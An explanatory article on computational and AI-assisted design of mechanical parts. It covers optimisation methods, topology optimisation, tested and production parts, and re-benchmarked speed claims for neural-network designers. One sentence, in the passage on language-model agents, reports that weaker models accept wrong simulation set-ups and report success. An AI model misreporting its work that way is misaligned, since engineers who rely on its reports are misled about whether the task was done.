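# What AI systems have designed so far: mechanical parts, materials and robot bodies

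## What does it mean for software to design a physical object?

Engineering design means choosing an object's shape, dimensions and material so that it does a given job. Engineers have used computers for this for more than sixty years. For much of that time, the software drew the part and calculated how it would behave, and a person used the results to decide what to change. In computational design, the software also makes the changes. Engineers and scientists have used such programs to propose brackets, stents, antennas, optical chips, crystals, proteins and robot bodies. Many of these designs exist only on a computer, but people have built and measured others. "AI-designed" can refer to either kind, and to several quite different methods, so a simple object helps to define the terms.

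### A beam with two dimensions

For a beam of fixed length with a rectangular cross-section b wide and h high, mass is proportional to bh. Bending stiffness, the force needed to make the beam sag by a given amount, is proportional to bh³. *Structural Beam Bending Analysis*, an MIT course note by Korb, gives the exact geometric factor as bh³/12. Halving b and doubling h leaves the mass unchanged but makes the stiffness proportional to (b/2)(2h)³ = 4bh³, four times the original.

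An engineer who gives this beam to a program must specify the *design space*, which is the set of all designs the program may consider, here every pair of values for b and h. The engineer must also specify the *objective*, which is the number the program tries to minimise or maximise, such as the mass, and any *constraints*, which are limits the design must respect, such as a required stiffness or a minimum wall thickness. Each run of the simulation on one candidate design is a *solve*. The textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) states the problem as minimising f(x) by varying x within its bounds, subject to g(x) ≤ 0, where x lists the design variables, f is the objective and g collects the constraints.

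For the beam, that means minimising bh subject to bh³ ≥ S, where S is the required stiffness. At any given height, the lightest beam that qualifies has b = S/h³ and a mass proportional to S/h², so a taller beam is always lighter. The problem as stated therefore has no best answer, and an optimiser will keep making the beam taller and thinner until a constraint stops it. If the engineer adds a minimum width b₀, the search ends at that limit, with h = (S/b₀)^(1/3), and the engineer's choice of b₀ has shaped the beam as much as the search has.

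A tall, thin beam, or blade, can twist under load. The University of Manchester's *Effect of Different Cross Sections* shows this in a classroom demonstration with three plastic strips, each 1 mm thick and 15 mm wide, glued flat in a stack to make a beam 15 mm wide and 3 mm deep. Turned on edge, the beam is 25 times as stiff, as the formula predicts, but the person pressing on it has to hold one end to keep it from twisting. The expression bh³ has no term for twisting, so a program that uses it alone will not avoid the blade. Autodesk's *Fusion 360 Introduction Generative Design*, a guide to a commercial CAD (computer-aided design) program, includes a similar problem in its tips. The solver it describes leaves out buckling, so a very narrow column can pass in simulation and then fail catastrophically at the first sideways disturbance. The guide suggests adding small sideways loads by hand.

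Optimisers tend to exploit any weakness in the model or the problem statement, producing what the textbook calls the "right answer to the wrong question". Without a lower bound on thickness, a program that minimises weight will arrive at negative thicknesses, because they give negative weight. The design space can also be too small. Gluing the three strips into an I-section makes the beam stable and 65 times as stiff as the flat stack, but no search over b and h can find this design because those variables describe only rectangular sections.

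People do much of the designing before the program starts, when they choose the variables, the objective and the limits. Afterwards they check the answer and often reformulate the problem. According to *Engineering Design Optimization*, this work frequently takes more expertise than conventional design does.

A solve for the beam is one multiplication. For a real part, it is usually a finite-element analysis, a simulation that divides the part into small elements and computes how each deforms under load. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) worked on a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that a balloon expands inside an artery. They described its geometry with about 1,650 adjustable values. Each solve took about two hours, and they allowed fifteen. Search methods differ mainly in how they use such a limited number of solves.

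### Ways of searching

A gradient method computes how much the objective would change with a small change in each design variable, then moves all the variables together in the direction that improves the objective. It needs few steps even when there are many variables. In one example in *Engineering Design Optimization*, a gradient method's function calls rise from 67 to 206 as the problem grows, while those of a method without gradients rise from 103 to more than 32,000. The functions must be reasonably smooth, and the search usually stops at a design that is better than similar designs but may be far from the best overall.

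The difficulty is getting the gradient. The obvious way is to nudge each variable in turn and simulate again, which costs one solve per variable and becomes hopeless with thousands of them. The *adjoint method* gets all the derivatives for about the cost of one extra solve. A simulation finds the state u of the part (for instance, the displacement of every point in the mesh) by solving equations R(u, x) = 0 for a given design x. The objective depends on x mostly through u, and the chain rule gives

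df/dx = ∂f/∂x − (∂f/∂u) (∂R/∂u)⁻¹ (∂R/∂x).

With one objective and a thousand variables, the factor ∂f/∂u is a single row and ∂R/∂x has a thousand columns. The inverse of a huge square matrix, ∂R/∂u, sits between them, and nobody computes it outright. Multiplying from the right requires solving a large linear system once for each of the thousand columns, while multiplying from the left requires solving only one system, (∂R/∂u)ᵀψ = (∂f/∂u)ᵀ, whose solution ψ can be used for every variable. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of outputs and hardly at all with the number of variables, as the textbook's chapter *Computing Derivatives* explains. A separate stress limit on every element would remove this advantage by adding an output for each one, so engineers combine the stresses into a few numbers.

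*From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (Kia, 2026) traces three kinds of design to this one idea: the optimisation of wings with hundreds of design variables; topology optimisation, which computes where in a given volume material should go; and the inverse design of nanophotonic devices, which starts from the wanted behaviour of light and computes a structure that produces it. But the approach requires derivatives of the simulation. Starostina and colleagues note that no off-the-shelf software supplies them for the stent, where each change passes through the CAD model, a fresh mesh, permanent deformation and contact between surfaces.

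Evolutionary search does not use gradients. The program keeps a population of designs, alters and recombines them at random, simulates the offspring and breeds the next generation from the best. It needs only a score for each design, so it works with any simulator and can handle yes-or-no choices and rough, noisy objectives. However, it has to run a simulation for every member of every generation. As a rule of thumb, methods without gradients become impractical beyond a few tens of variables.

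One way to reduce the computing time is to use a *surrogate model*, a fast learned approximation of the slow simulation, often a neural network. In *Artificial Intelligence in Generative Design*, Peckham, Raines and colleagues (2025) reviewed 88 studies and found that 43 used surrogates, most often with a genetic algorithm, the most common form of evolutionary search. The training data usually come from the slow simulation itself, and one group in the review ran 31,200 fluid-flow simulations to collect them. Because the surrogate guides the search, its errors can cause the search to miss better designs. A full simulation at the end will expose a bad final design, but it will not recover the ones that were missed.

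Bayesian optimisation also builds a model of the results so far, but its model is statistical, includes its own uncertainty and is updated after every trial. An *acquisition function*, which is quick to compute, then scores each possible next trial. The score balances exploring poorly understood regions against exploiting those that already look good, according to *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026). The method suits slow simulations and laboratory experiments with a handful of settings, but not the full stent, because the versions made for many variables use 50 to 500 evaluations even in their smallest tests. However, Starostina and colleagues found that a good Bayesian optimiser was competitive with language models on a single bend of the stent with four adjustable values.

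Generative models instead learn from a collection of existing designs. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces candidates while a second is trained to distinguish them from the real examples, and training continues until the candidates look right. The trained model can then produce new designs very quickly, but a design that looks right may not work. Peckham and colleagues observe that such models learn "the what not the why", and that when training compares images pixel by pixel, a one-pixel error can cut a thin beam in two while barely affecting the training score.

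In reinforcement learning, a program takes a series of actions, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward in later attempts. In design, the actions might set parameters or place material, and a simulation might supply the reward. The approach is rare in this field, appearing in three of the 88 studies. *Generative Design by Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used it to get more varied designs from topology optimisation, which otherwise tends to give one answer per problem.

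The newest approach is the LLM agent, a large language model that uses tools over many steps. In the stent study, the model was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It writes a short file that sets dimensions, and other software checks the file, builds the CAD model, meshes it and runs the simulation. The model then receives tables of strain for each named feature of the stent, which give it far more information than a score, including where the part is strained. It can also analyse the full results with its own code before proposing up to three more designs. People still have to define which aspects of the geometry can change. They also have to write the simulation set-up, because weaker language models accept wrong set-ups and report success.

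### Which of these are artificial intelligence?

The term "AI" is used loosely, and sellers have reasons to keep it that way. Few would dispute the label for neural-network surrogates, generative models, reinforcement learning and LLM agents, all of which learn from data. Gradient methods, the adjoint method and topology optimisation are numerical mathematics, and engineers used them well before the current wave of AI. Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation fall in between because AI researchers have long worked on both, yet neither needs a neural network. Peckham and colleagues classify genetic algorithms as a generative design technique, not as AI.

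The term "generative design" causes most of the confusion because it sounds like "generative AI" but usually means something else. *Integrating Deep Learning into CAD/CAE System* (2020) describes an industry "rebranding" topology optimisation as generative design in CAD tools that contained no deep learning. Autodesk advertises its generative design as "AI-powered", but its user guide describes the core mechanism as a level-set method, a form of topology optimisation that moves a shape's boundary step by step.

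According to Autodesk's *Topology Optimization is not Generative Design*, topology optimisation trims a part that a person has already modelled and returns one result, whereas generative design starts from loads, forbidden regions and surfaces to preserve, and the software comes up with the concepts. This difference matters to the user, but it does not show that the software has learned from data. *Deep Generative Design* (2019) describes the usual generative design process as running topology optimisation many times with different settings. It also allows that topology optimisation counts as AI "in a broad way", and McClelland's account of AI designing brackets and mounts for NASA spacecraft, in *Evolved Structures* (2024), should be read in that broad sense. Even for these parts, a CAD specialist begins by drawing the surfaces where the part meets its neighbours, according to NASA's *Generative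 Design*.

### From simulation to production

Whatever the method, the evidence for a design can reach one of four levels. At the lowest, someone has only *simulated* it. A simulation can rank many candidates and weed out the hopeless ones without anyone having to build them. But a search that keeps the best-scoring candidates will favour designs whose performance the simulation overestimates, so the errors do not average out. Testing the design in a better simulation is a partial check. The search behind one of the stent designs tried to reduce a high percentile of the strain in the stent's bends, and in the model that guided the search, this was 25% lower than in the original. In an independent and more detailed model that added crimping and damage, the new design was 14% less strained than the original. The two figures come from different loading histories, so the gap between them is only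 a rough guide to how much the first model overestimated the improvement, but there was an improvement in both simulations. Few researchers in this field seem to be planning further tests. Of the 88 studies that Peckham and colleagues reviewed, seven named more validation or testing as an aim for future work, and three named manufacturability.

Once someone has *built* and measured the object, they know that its shape can be made, and they may find effects that the model left out, such as twisting in the upright beam. Engineers call the difference between simulated and built behaviour the *reality gap*. Bench tests still reveal little about wear, corrosion or loads that nobody thought to apply.

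Those come to light when the object is *tested in use*, doing its job in its real surroundings. Such tests often involve only a few units, with no conventional part working alongside for comparison. A design is *in production* when a manufacturer makes it regularly at an acceptable cost and quality. This is strong evidence that the design is good enough, but weaker evidence that it is better than the alternatives, because firms also keep parts that are merely cheap or already certified.

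### Superhuman design

How good a design looks also depends on the *baseline*, the design it is compared with. The upright plastic beam is 25 times as stiff as the flat one but less than half as stiff as the I-section, though all three use the same material.

A *superhuman design* is one that beats the best expert design for the same full requirements, as measured on the built object. A blade that wins only on stiffness does not qualify if the job also requires it not to twist. Designing faster does not count either. McClelland reports that software designs for a telescope bracket, finished in about an hour, were stiffer, stronger and easier to make than designs that two experts developed over two days. The software saved a lot of time, but what two experts produce in two days may not be the best that experts can do. Of the 88 reviewed studies, 67 listed speed as a benefit of AI, while six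 listed better-performing designs.

Forecasters of fast industrial growth care about superhuman design because machines make other machines. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, describes a possible feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In that argument, making robots twice as easy to build also doubles the rate at which their numbers grow, so software that was better than any engineer at designing hardware could speed up the loop.

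## How does topology optimisation shape a part, and what has it saved?

Car and aircraft makers have used topology optimisation for decades to make load-bearing parts lighter. The method varies the amount of material at each point in a given volume, rather than just a few dimensions such as a beam's width and height, so it can produce holes, ribs and struts that nobody drew.

### The density method

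The engineer specifies the volume, the supports, the loads and the share of the volume that material may fill. The program then divides the volume into finite elements. Ideally each element would be either solid or empty, but gradient methods need variables that change smoothly. The most common method, SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalisation), therefore gives each element a density ρ anywhere between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). The density determines the element's stiffness by a rule that Ježek, Kopačka and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential topology optimization*, write as

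E(ρ) = E_min + ρᵖ(E₀ − E_min).

Here E₀ is the stiffness of the solid material, E_min is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable where there is no material, and the exponent p is usually 3.

The exponent p pushes the densities towards 0 or 1. With p = 3, an element at half density has only about an eighth of the stiffness of a solid one, since 0.5³ = 0.125. Suppose two elements carry a load side by side, and there is enough material to fill one of them. Spreading the material evenly over both gives two eighths of a solid element's stiffness, a quarter of what filling one would give. With p = 1 the two arrangements would be equally stiff, and the design could end up with large areas of half-dense "grey" material that no one can cut from a block of metal.

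The objective is the compliance, J = FᵀU, where F lists the forces on the part and U the displacements they cause. The less the part gives under its load, the smaller J is. Each round begins with a finite-element analysis, which finds U by solving KU = F, where K is the stiffness matrix of the whole part. The program then computes the sensitivities, which are the changes in J for a small change in each density. The forces stay the same, so a small change dK in the stiffness must satisfy K dU = −dK U, and therefore dJ = FᵀdU = −UᵀdK U. For a single element this becomes

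∂J/∂ρ = −pρᵖ⁻¹(E₀ − E_min) uᵀk₀u,

where u holds the displacements at that element's corners and k₀ is its stiffness matrix for a material of unit stiffness. The analysis has already supplied everything on the right-hand side, so compliance does not need even the one extra solve of the adjoint method. The term uᵀk₀u is large in heavily strained elements, where extra material helps most. The factor ρᵖ⁻¹ favours elements that are already dense. With p = 3, extra material does four times as much good in an element with density 0.8 as in an equally strained one with density 0.4.

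Without a filter, the method tends to produce checkerboards of solid and empty elements, and the design changes with the fineness of the mesh. The filter addresses both problems by replacing each element's sensitivity with a weighted average over the neighbours within a chosen radius. It also prevents features below a certain size. An update rule then moves material to the elements where it improves the design most, keeping the total within the volume limit, and the next round starts with a new analysis.

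The loop produces a density map with stair-stepped, slightly blurred edges, and someone has to turn it into a clean shape. Ježek and colleagues automated much of this step by passing the map to a level-set method, which refines the boundary. In simulations of two standard test problems, the final designs were about as stiff as those from a level-set method used alone, and one of them took less than a quarter of the time.

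### From research to commercial software

In 1904 A. G. M. Michell worked out criteria for the lightest possible trusses. *Assessing Finite Element Choice in Structural Topology Optimization and A Posteriori Error* (Nayak, Shafeequdheen and Rowthu, 2026) dates the modern field from 1988, when Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi published a numerical method for distributing material through a continuous volume. Bendsøe then introduced SIMP, and Ole Sigmund's 99-line program later made it easy for students and researchers to try. In the 1990s Mike Xie and Grant Steven developed a cruder alternative, evolutionary structural optimisation, which starts with a solid block and repeatedly deletes the least stressed elements. Despite its name, it does not breed a population of designs.

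SIMP is still the dominant method in industry, according to Ježek and colleagues, and all the major simulation packages that offer topology optimisation include density methods. Commercial generative design programs also try several materials and manufacturing processes, and produce a CAD model the engineer can edit. In Autodesk's Fusion 360, for example, the engineer can restrict the search to shapes that a particular kind of milling machine can cut.

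### Designs on the computer

In *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017), Niels Aage and colleagues used a supercomputer to design the inside of a full-size wing of the Boeing 777 type. Their model had 1.1 billion elements, and its resolution was more than a hundred times that of earlier work. The resulting structure resembles the bone inside a bird's beak. The team estimated that the wing would be 2–5% lighter than current ones and save 40–200 tonnes of fuel per aircraft each year. Aage told Cosmos' *Looking to improve aeroplanes, computer designs bird wing* that it "would be very hard to construct with current technologies", and nobody has shown that it can be made at a reasonable cost.

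The 2–5% saving is smaller than those for brackets, probably because aircraft makers have spent decades removing weight from wings. Less effort has gone into lightening bridge decks. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) applied the same approach to the steel girder under the road of Turkey's Osman Gazi Bridge. Girders of this type have barely changed in 60 years. The model had 2.1 billion elements and ran for up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores. The resulting design was too intricate to build, so the team copied only its main features into an ordinary plate girder. This girder has six internal cross-walls per section instead of five, and four of them curve towards the hangers.

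This simplified girder was 12.7% lighter than the real one, and 28.4% lighter once the team also optimised its plate thicknesses. An earlier study had saved 13.8% by optimising plate thicknesses in the conventional layout. The new layout is therefore about 17% lighter than a conventional girder with similarly optimised plates, which is a fairer measure of what topology optimisation added. The girder exists only in simulation, and the team left detailed checks of buckling, fatigue and wind vibration for later.

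### Parts on the test bench

NASA's Evolved Structures programme uses Fusion 360 and has built its designs. *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2022) compares the software's designs for a telescope bracket with those of two expert engineers. The bracket had to hold a 1.35 kg optical assembly on a balloon-borne telescope, weigh about 0.2 kg and have no natural vibration below 100 Hz. McClelland scored each design by dividing its lowest vibration frequency by its mass. The engineers' third version scored 240 Hz/kg, against 740 for a software design meant for milling and 885 for one meant for 3D printing. Peak stress was seven to nine times lower in the software designs. He left out the engineers' fourth version, which met the requirements, because neither milling nor printing could readily produce it.

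McClelland's team then had four versions of the software's bracket made. In vibration tests of three of them, the lowest frequency was within 3% of the simulated value. The brackets held much more before failing than the simulation predicted, usually over three times as much. But the milled bracket was stronger than the printed ones, the opposite of what the simulation predicted. McClelland suggests that the material data for the printed alloys were less accurate. These tests are good evidence that the software's brackets work, but the team didn't build the experts' designs, so the margin over them is still based on simulation.

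The programme had produced 20 other parts by 2022, including an optical bench that replaced seven separate pieces. Ordinary milling machines could cut most of them despite their bone-like shapes, and 3D printing was critical for only one, a large titanium mount. In 2024 McClelland listed missions that planned to use such parts, including Mars Sample Return and Dragonfly, a rotorcraft bound for Saturn's moon Titan.

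The experts in NASA's comparison had two days, and an open contest in 2013 shows what people can do with more time and more competition. General Electric challenged the public to cut the weight of a titanium bracket, used for handling jet engines, by 30%. GE (2013) reports that it received nearly 700 designs from 56 countries. M Arie Kurniawan, an Indonesian engineer, won with a design inspired by the H-beam that cut the bracket from 2,033 to 327 grams, a saving of 84%. GE printed the ten finalists' brackets and pulled on them with forces of 8,000 to 9,500 pounds. One failed, and the other nine went on to a twisting test.

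Morgan, Levatti and colleagues (2014), in *GE Jet Engine Bracket Challenge*, found that many entrants had used topology optimisation as a starting point. Ten of them named their software or algorithm, and their brackets weighed between 13% and 61% of the original. Only two of those ten published peak stresses within the metal's elastic limit, and their brackets weighed 18% and 23% of the original. Kurniawan's bracket weighed 16% and survived GE's tests. The contest therefore gives no sign that software beat the best human designers, but it was not a clean comparison because entrants could use any tools. Entrants who recorded their hours spent 40 to 160 on a design.

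The 84% reduction was probably possible partly because the original bracket was far from optimal. About 70% of all the entries removed at least 60% of its weight, and more than a quarter of the entrants whose background is known were students. Most of these entries were never physically tested, however.

### Parts in production

Some 3D-printed parts are not topology-optimised, although optimised parts often need printing. Airbus (2026) has started fitting large printed titanium parts around the cargo door of its A350 airliner in series production, with exactly the same geometry as the forged parts they replace. The savings come from the printing process, since conventional methods can turn 80–95% of the purchased titanium into scrap for recycling. Airbus plans to redesign parts later to take advantage of printing.

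Optimised shapes have reached production mainly in very expensive cars. The American firm Czinger fits its hypercar with a printed aluminium gearbox case. ASME's *3D Printing Meets High Performance in Czinger Hypercars* describes it as the first topology-optimised printed case to go beyond a prototype into production. Divergent, a Californian company that designs and prints car structures, has worked on suspension parts for the McLaren W1 and the Bugatti Tourbillon. According to 3Dnatives' *Bugatti unveils Tourbillon, the next-gen hypercar with 3D-printed chassis* (2024), the Tourbillon's suspension is 45% lighter. The comparison is with the steel suspension of an earlier Bugatti, the Chiron. Because the new suspension has a different layout and is made of aluminium, which is about a third as dense as steel, it is unclear how much of the 45% came from the optimised shapes.

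Vendors' figures have the same weakness. Autodesk's *Generative design accelerates the BAC Mono street-legal race car into the future* reports wheels that weigh 2.2 kg each, 35% lighter than "standard wheels", but does not show how well optimised the standard wheels were. BAC, the carmaker, told the software to consider only shapes that a five-axis milling machine could cut, because 3D-printing a set of wheels could have cost tens of thousands of dollars. For larger volumes, BMW has been combining generative design with a process that prints parts from welding wire, and it plans to use that process in series production from 2027 (BMW Group, 2026).

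### What the mathematics leaves out

Minimising compliance makes a part stiff overall but does not guarantee that it is strong everywhere. When Morgan and colleagues ran SIMP on the GE bracket, the result had only 8% of the original mass, but a stress analysis showed stresses far above the elastic limit near the pin and the rear bolts. The people who designed the lighter contest entries of similar shape had avoided this by putting material at the weak points. Their entries had a lower top surface at the pin, and one finalist's had a sturdier leg at the bolt hole.

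Engineers can add stress limits to the optimisation. *Stress-constrained Topology Optimization for Metamaterial Microstructure Design* (2026) combines the limits for all the elements into a single function, so it needs only one adjoint solve per set of loads. The method can also limit fatigue, the gradual cracking of a part under repeated loads. But fatigue criteria can give markedly different predictions, so the engineer has to choose one that suits the material and the loading.

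Compliance also doesn't account for buckling, the sudden sideways failure of a slender strut in compression. Limits on buckling are awkward to add because a part can buckle in many ways, each at a different load. When the optimiser strengthens the part against one, another may then happen at the lowest load, so the load it has to raise keeps changing. Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine these loads into one constraint, as in *Topology optimization with buckling constraints* (2026).

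Optimised designs often have overhangs, undercuts and closed cavities, which are difficult to produce at scale with conventional processes. 3D printing handles them better but has had limited industrial uptake, according to *Manufacturing Complex Structures Through Interfacial Self-Organization* (2026). Shallow overhangs still need temporary supports during printing, and Morgan and colleagues noticed that one GE finalist design had hollow legs that might need internal supports that nobody could remove afterwards. *Lattice Structure Optimization for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) adds penalties for overhangs and closed cavities to the objective. Without them, the optimiser readily produced both, along with passages too restricted for leftover metal powder to escape. The researchers used the penalties to generate designs and printed some of them in metal.

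Cost is harder to express as a formula, and engineers usually account for it indirectly, as BAC did when it ruled out printing. Engineers also have many other requirements in mind that they never enter into the program. *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures* (Ha, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises interviews and surveys in which practising engineers said they were willing to use topology optimisation more, but gave "too black-box" as one reason for holding back. One designer thought the struts in a finished design looked too thin and thickened them. Such edits can undo part of what the optimisation achieved.

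### Interrupting the optimiser

*Human-Informed Topology Optimization* (Ha and Carstensen, 2023) introduced HiTop, a method from MIT that lets engineers make such edits partway through the optimisation. The program pauses after 50 rounds, when the main layout is visible. The engineer circles a doubtful region and raises the minimum feature size there, and the optimisation resumes. In one example, the engineer doubled the minimum thickness in a region with three thin struts, and the program replaced them with two thicker ones. The rest of the design also adjusts, which does not happen when someone thickens a strut after the optimisation has finished.

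HiTop takes about ten minutes, whereas a full optimisation that includes buckling or stress can take hours. But with HiTop, "you don't get something that's quite as good," Josephine Carstensen, who leads the work, told Chandler in *Integrating humans with AI in structural design*. She sees a use for HiTop in small firms and in places with little computing power.

Choosing the right region can take several attempts, so the group added a neural network that suggests one. MIT announced this "AI copilot", HiTopAI, in November 2026. It could help with buildings and bridges, where engineers have been slower to adopt topology optimisation, partly because they need to trust the result (Winn, 2026, *New AI "copilot" helps engineers design better structures*). Optimised layouts can also have eight or more beams meeting at one point, which is difficult to build.

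In the main demonstration, the network picked out the longest strut in an L-shaped bracket. A user spent 15 seconds adjusting the selection and tripled the minimum thickness there. The final design could carry 39% more load before buckling than the layout at the pause, with the same limit on material. The process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for a conventional run. In a second example, the same kind of change reduced the number of struts meeting at a crowded joint from six to five and widened the smallest angle between them from 20° to 41°. Both results come from simulations of two-dimensional parts.

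Most of the engineering judgement in the bracket example came from people. Ha and colleagues trained the network to find the longest strut, assuming the user would want to change it. This choice worked for the bracket because its longest strut was in compression and was the first to buckle. Thickening a long strut in tension would not have had the same effect, and the network has no information about which struts are in compression. It learned from about 77,000 examples labelled by another program, not from engineers' real choices, and its selections overlapped only moderately with the labels in tests. The researchers have not yet compared engineers who use the copilot with engineers who work without it.

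## Have neural networks made part design faster?

Topology optimisation starts from scratch for every new problem. If an engineer moves a support, the program has to repeat all the finite-element analyses, often 150 or more. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tried to avoid this by solving thousands of problems in advance and training a neural network on the answers. The trained network takes in the loads, the supports and the volume limit, and outputs a near-optimal shape at once. A density map on a regular grid has the same form as a greyscale image, so researchers could borrow networks developed for pictures. Lutheran, Das and Tabarraei (2026), in *Physics-Informed Transformer for Real-Time High-Fidelity Topology Optimization*, describe the goal as real-time design, with a single pass through a network replacing the repeated analyses.

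Published speed-ups from neural networks are often large. Yang and Wang collected 26 reported speed-ups from a random sample of articles for *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026). The median speed-up over classical optimisation was 24.5 times, and the highest was 300,000 times. But when they tested released code for eight methods, some speed-ups shrank to low single digits or disappeared.

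### A network trained on two million designs

*Optimize Any Topology* (Heyrani Nobari, Picard and colleagues, 2025) introduced OAT, one of the most general of these models. Earlier networks typically handled a square grid, one force and a few dozen arrangements of supports. The OAT team generated two million problems on rectangles of many proportions, with loads and supports in random places, and solved each one with SIMP. They added 194,000 designs from earlier datasets. The data include a description of the problem for 894,000 of the designs.

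OAT has two parts. An *autoencoder*, trained on all the designs, compresses a shape into a grid of 64 × 64 numbers and can expand it again at any resolution. A *diffusion model*, trained on the 894,000 designs with descriptions, produces new compressed shapes. During training, the program mixes each compressed design z with random noise ε,

z_t = √α z + √(1 − α) ε,

where α ranges from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The model receives z_t along with the problem: the points where forces act, the fixed points, the volume limit and the proportions of the rectangle. It learns to predict v = √α ε − √(1 − α) z, which is enough to recover the clean design because z = √α z_t − √(1 − α) v. Predictions from very noisy inputs are rough, so to design a new part OAT starts from pure noise and removes it in 20 steps. The autoencoder then expands the result. This takes about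 half a second on a graphics processor (GPU) and involves no finite-element analysis.

The usual score is the *compliance error*, the percentage by which a design's compliance exceeds that of a SIMP design for the same problem. On the standard benchmark of 64 × 64 grids, OAT's mean error was 1.74%, compared with 2.59% for the best earlier model. Refining OAT's designs with ten rounds of SIMP cut the error to 0.05%. However, the benchmark is fairly easy, because each problem has a single force and one of 42 arrangements of supports. The older designs in OAT's training data have similarly restricted set-ups.

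On fully random problems, 39% of OAT's designs failed, meaning they had more than twice the compliance of the SIMP designs. Some failed designs looked almost right but lacked material at a load or support. Ten rounds of SIMP on OAT's designs cut the failure rate to 16%, so most of the failures needed only small repairs.

*TopoMamba* (Lou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller model than OAT, with 7 million adjustable parameters instead of 730 million, and only 30,000 training designs. The network receives a map of the stresses from a finite-element analysis and the position of each support relative to the load. It then predicts the layout in one pass, and a few rounds of SIMP clean it up. On the 64 × 64 benchmark, the mean error was 2.91% before the clean-up and 0.17% after ten rounds, excluding designs with errors above 1,000%. The process took 0.48 seconds, compared with 10.59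 seconds for SIMP alone. OAT was more accurate, but TopoMamba came close with far less training data. The physics input mattered most on unfamiliar problems, where removing it raised the error from 1.8% to 10%.

### The 2022 critique

*On the use of Artificial Neural Networks in Topology Optimisation* (Woldseth et al., 2022) reviewed more than a hundred papers and recommended that researchers give up on networks that skip the iterations altogether. Niels Aage and Ole Sigmund, who helped write the review, are two leading developers of the classical methods. The review found that many papers tested networks on problems very similar to the training examples, or scored designs by comparing pixels, which is a poor measure of whether a part will hold.

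Their main objection was that a tiny change in a problem can completely change the best design. In their example, the best support for a vertical load is a single vertical bar, with a compliance of 7.26. If the load tilts by about half a degree, the best design gains a thin second bar. The two-bar design performs well in both cases, with compliances of 7.37 and 7.56. The single bar's compliance rises to 1.6 billion under the tilted load, which means it collapses. A network that gives similar answers to similar problems will give wrong answers near these abrupt changes, and it might need an unlimited number of examples to learn them all.

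OAT's failures on random problems fit this prediction. But OAT covers far more loads, supports and shapes than the 2022 networks did, so the lack of generality the team criticised was partly due to training data.

### Racing a faster classical program

A reported speed-up also depends on how fast the classical program is. To measure this effect, Yang and Wang ran OAT and SIMP on the same workstation, using five test problems at each grid size. They kept the SIMP algorithm but solved its equations with a faster method on the GPU, using techniques that others had published years before OAT. OAT's advantage on 256 × 256 grids shrank with each correction:

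| Classical program | OAT's speed-up |
|---|---|
| OAT's own SIMP code, as timed in the OAT article | 134× |
| The same code, rerun on the new workstation | 78.6× |
| Efficient SIMP code, full 150 rounds | 18.6× |
| Efficient SIMP code, stopped when its design is as good as OAT's | 3.5× |

For the last row, Yang and Wang looked for the smallest number of SIMP rounds that gave a design at least as stiff as OAT's without using more material. They chose this point after the runs, which a user could not do, so the figure is a best case for SIMP. Even so, SIMP matched OAT within 150 rounds on only three of the five problems. When they ignored the amount of material, OAT was 1.7 times as fast, and on a larger set of 25 problems it was about 1.5 times as fast whether or not they counted material. On 64 × 64 grids, neither method was clearly faster. They ran OAT on one design at a time, without the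 batching in its own script, so it may do better when it has many problems to solve.

The other method they studied closely, HGTO, needs no advance training. It describes the shape with a neural network, and the optimiser adjusts the network's weights instead of the densities. HGTO took 2.0 to 6.5 times as long as the efficient classical program to reach the same stiffness. A likely explanation, from Manoj Sanu, Aragón and Bessa's *Neural Topology Optimization* (2024), is that describing the shape this way adds bumps to a fairly smooth problem, so the optimiser usually needs more rounds. The bumps may help on problems with many local optima. In a two-bar example with stress limits, the optimiser missed the best design on its own but found it when the design was described by a network with three weights.

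Yang and Wang also examined 57 openly accessible articles, 28 of which made speed claims. Language models did the main assessment and judged that eight of the 28 compared designs of unequal quality. Most of the eight compared the time for a full classical run with the time for a network whose designs were measurably worse. Yang and Wang themselves counted 11, and the models often disagreed with one another, so the true rate is uncertain. In 15 articles, it was impossible to tell whether the classical program was efficient.

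Seven of the speed claims came with public code, and the code ran for six:

- A network that estimates heat conduction had a reported advantage of at least 2,280 times, but was only 3.6 times faster than an efficient solver.
- Another method was slower than SIMP on a GPU.
- A network that speeds up part of the classical loop kept its small advantage of about 1.15 times.
- A generator that produces designs in one step remained about 16,000 times faster than its article's own classical program, but its designs were only about half as stiff as fully optimised ones. The classical program also needed more than 4,600 analyses for a small problem, so a better algorithm might close much of the gap.
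- Two methods could not be compared fairly.

All the comparisons that worked used simulations of two-dimensional designs.

### When does the training pay off?

These times leave out the cost of creating the training data and training the network. If the data cost D, the training costs T, and each design takes t_c seconds with the classical program and t_n with the network, the network saves time overall only after

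N = (D + T) / (t_c − t_n)

uses. For a fair result, t_c should be the time the classical program needs to match the network's accuracy. Two studies of simulation more broadly, *Breakeven complexity* (2026) and *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026), define the break-even point this way.

OAT's data took the equivalent of 168 days on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and its final training run took 16, for a total of 184 days, or about 15.9 million seconds. In the OAT article, SIMP takes 68.3 seconds for a 256 × 256 design and OAT takes 0.51, a saving of 67.8 seconds. At that rate, OAT has to produce about 230,000 designs before the time saved equals the time spent on data and training. (The article gives 2.32 million, without listing its inputs.) Compared with the efficient program's full run of 8.76 seconds, OAT breaks even after 1.9 million designs.

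At equal quality, the mean saving is at least 3 seconds per design, and Yang and Wang put the break-even point at no more than 5.3 million designs. An office that ran 1,000 optimisations every working day would need about 21 years to reach it. Yang and Wang count an hour on an H100 as equal to an hour on the cheaper GPU in their workstation, so the calculation measures computing time, not money.

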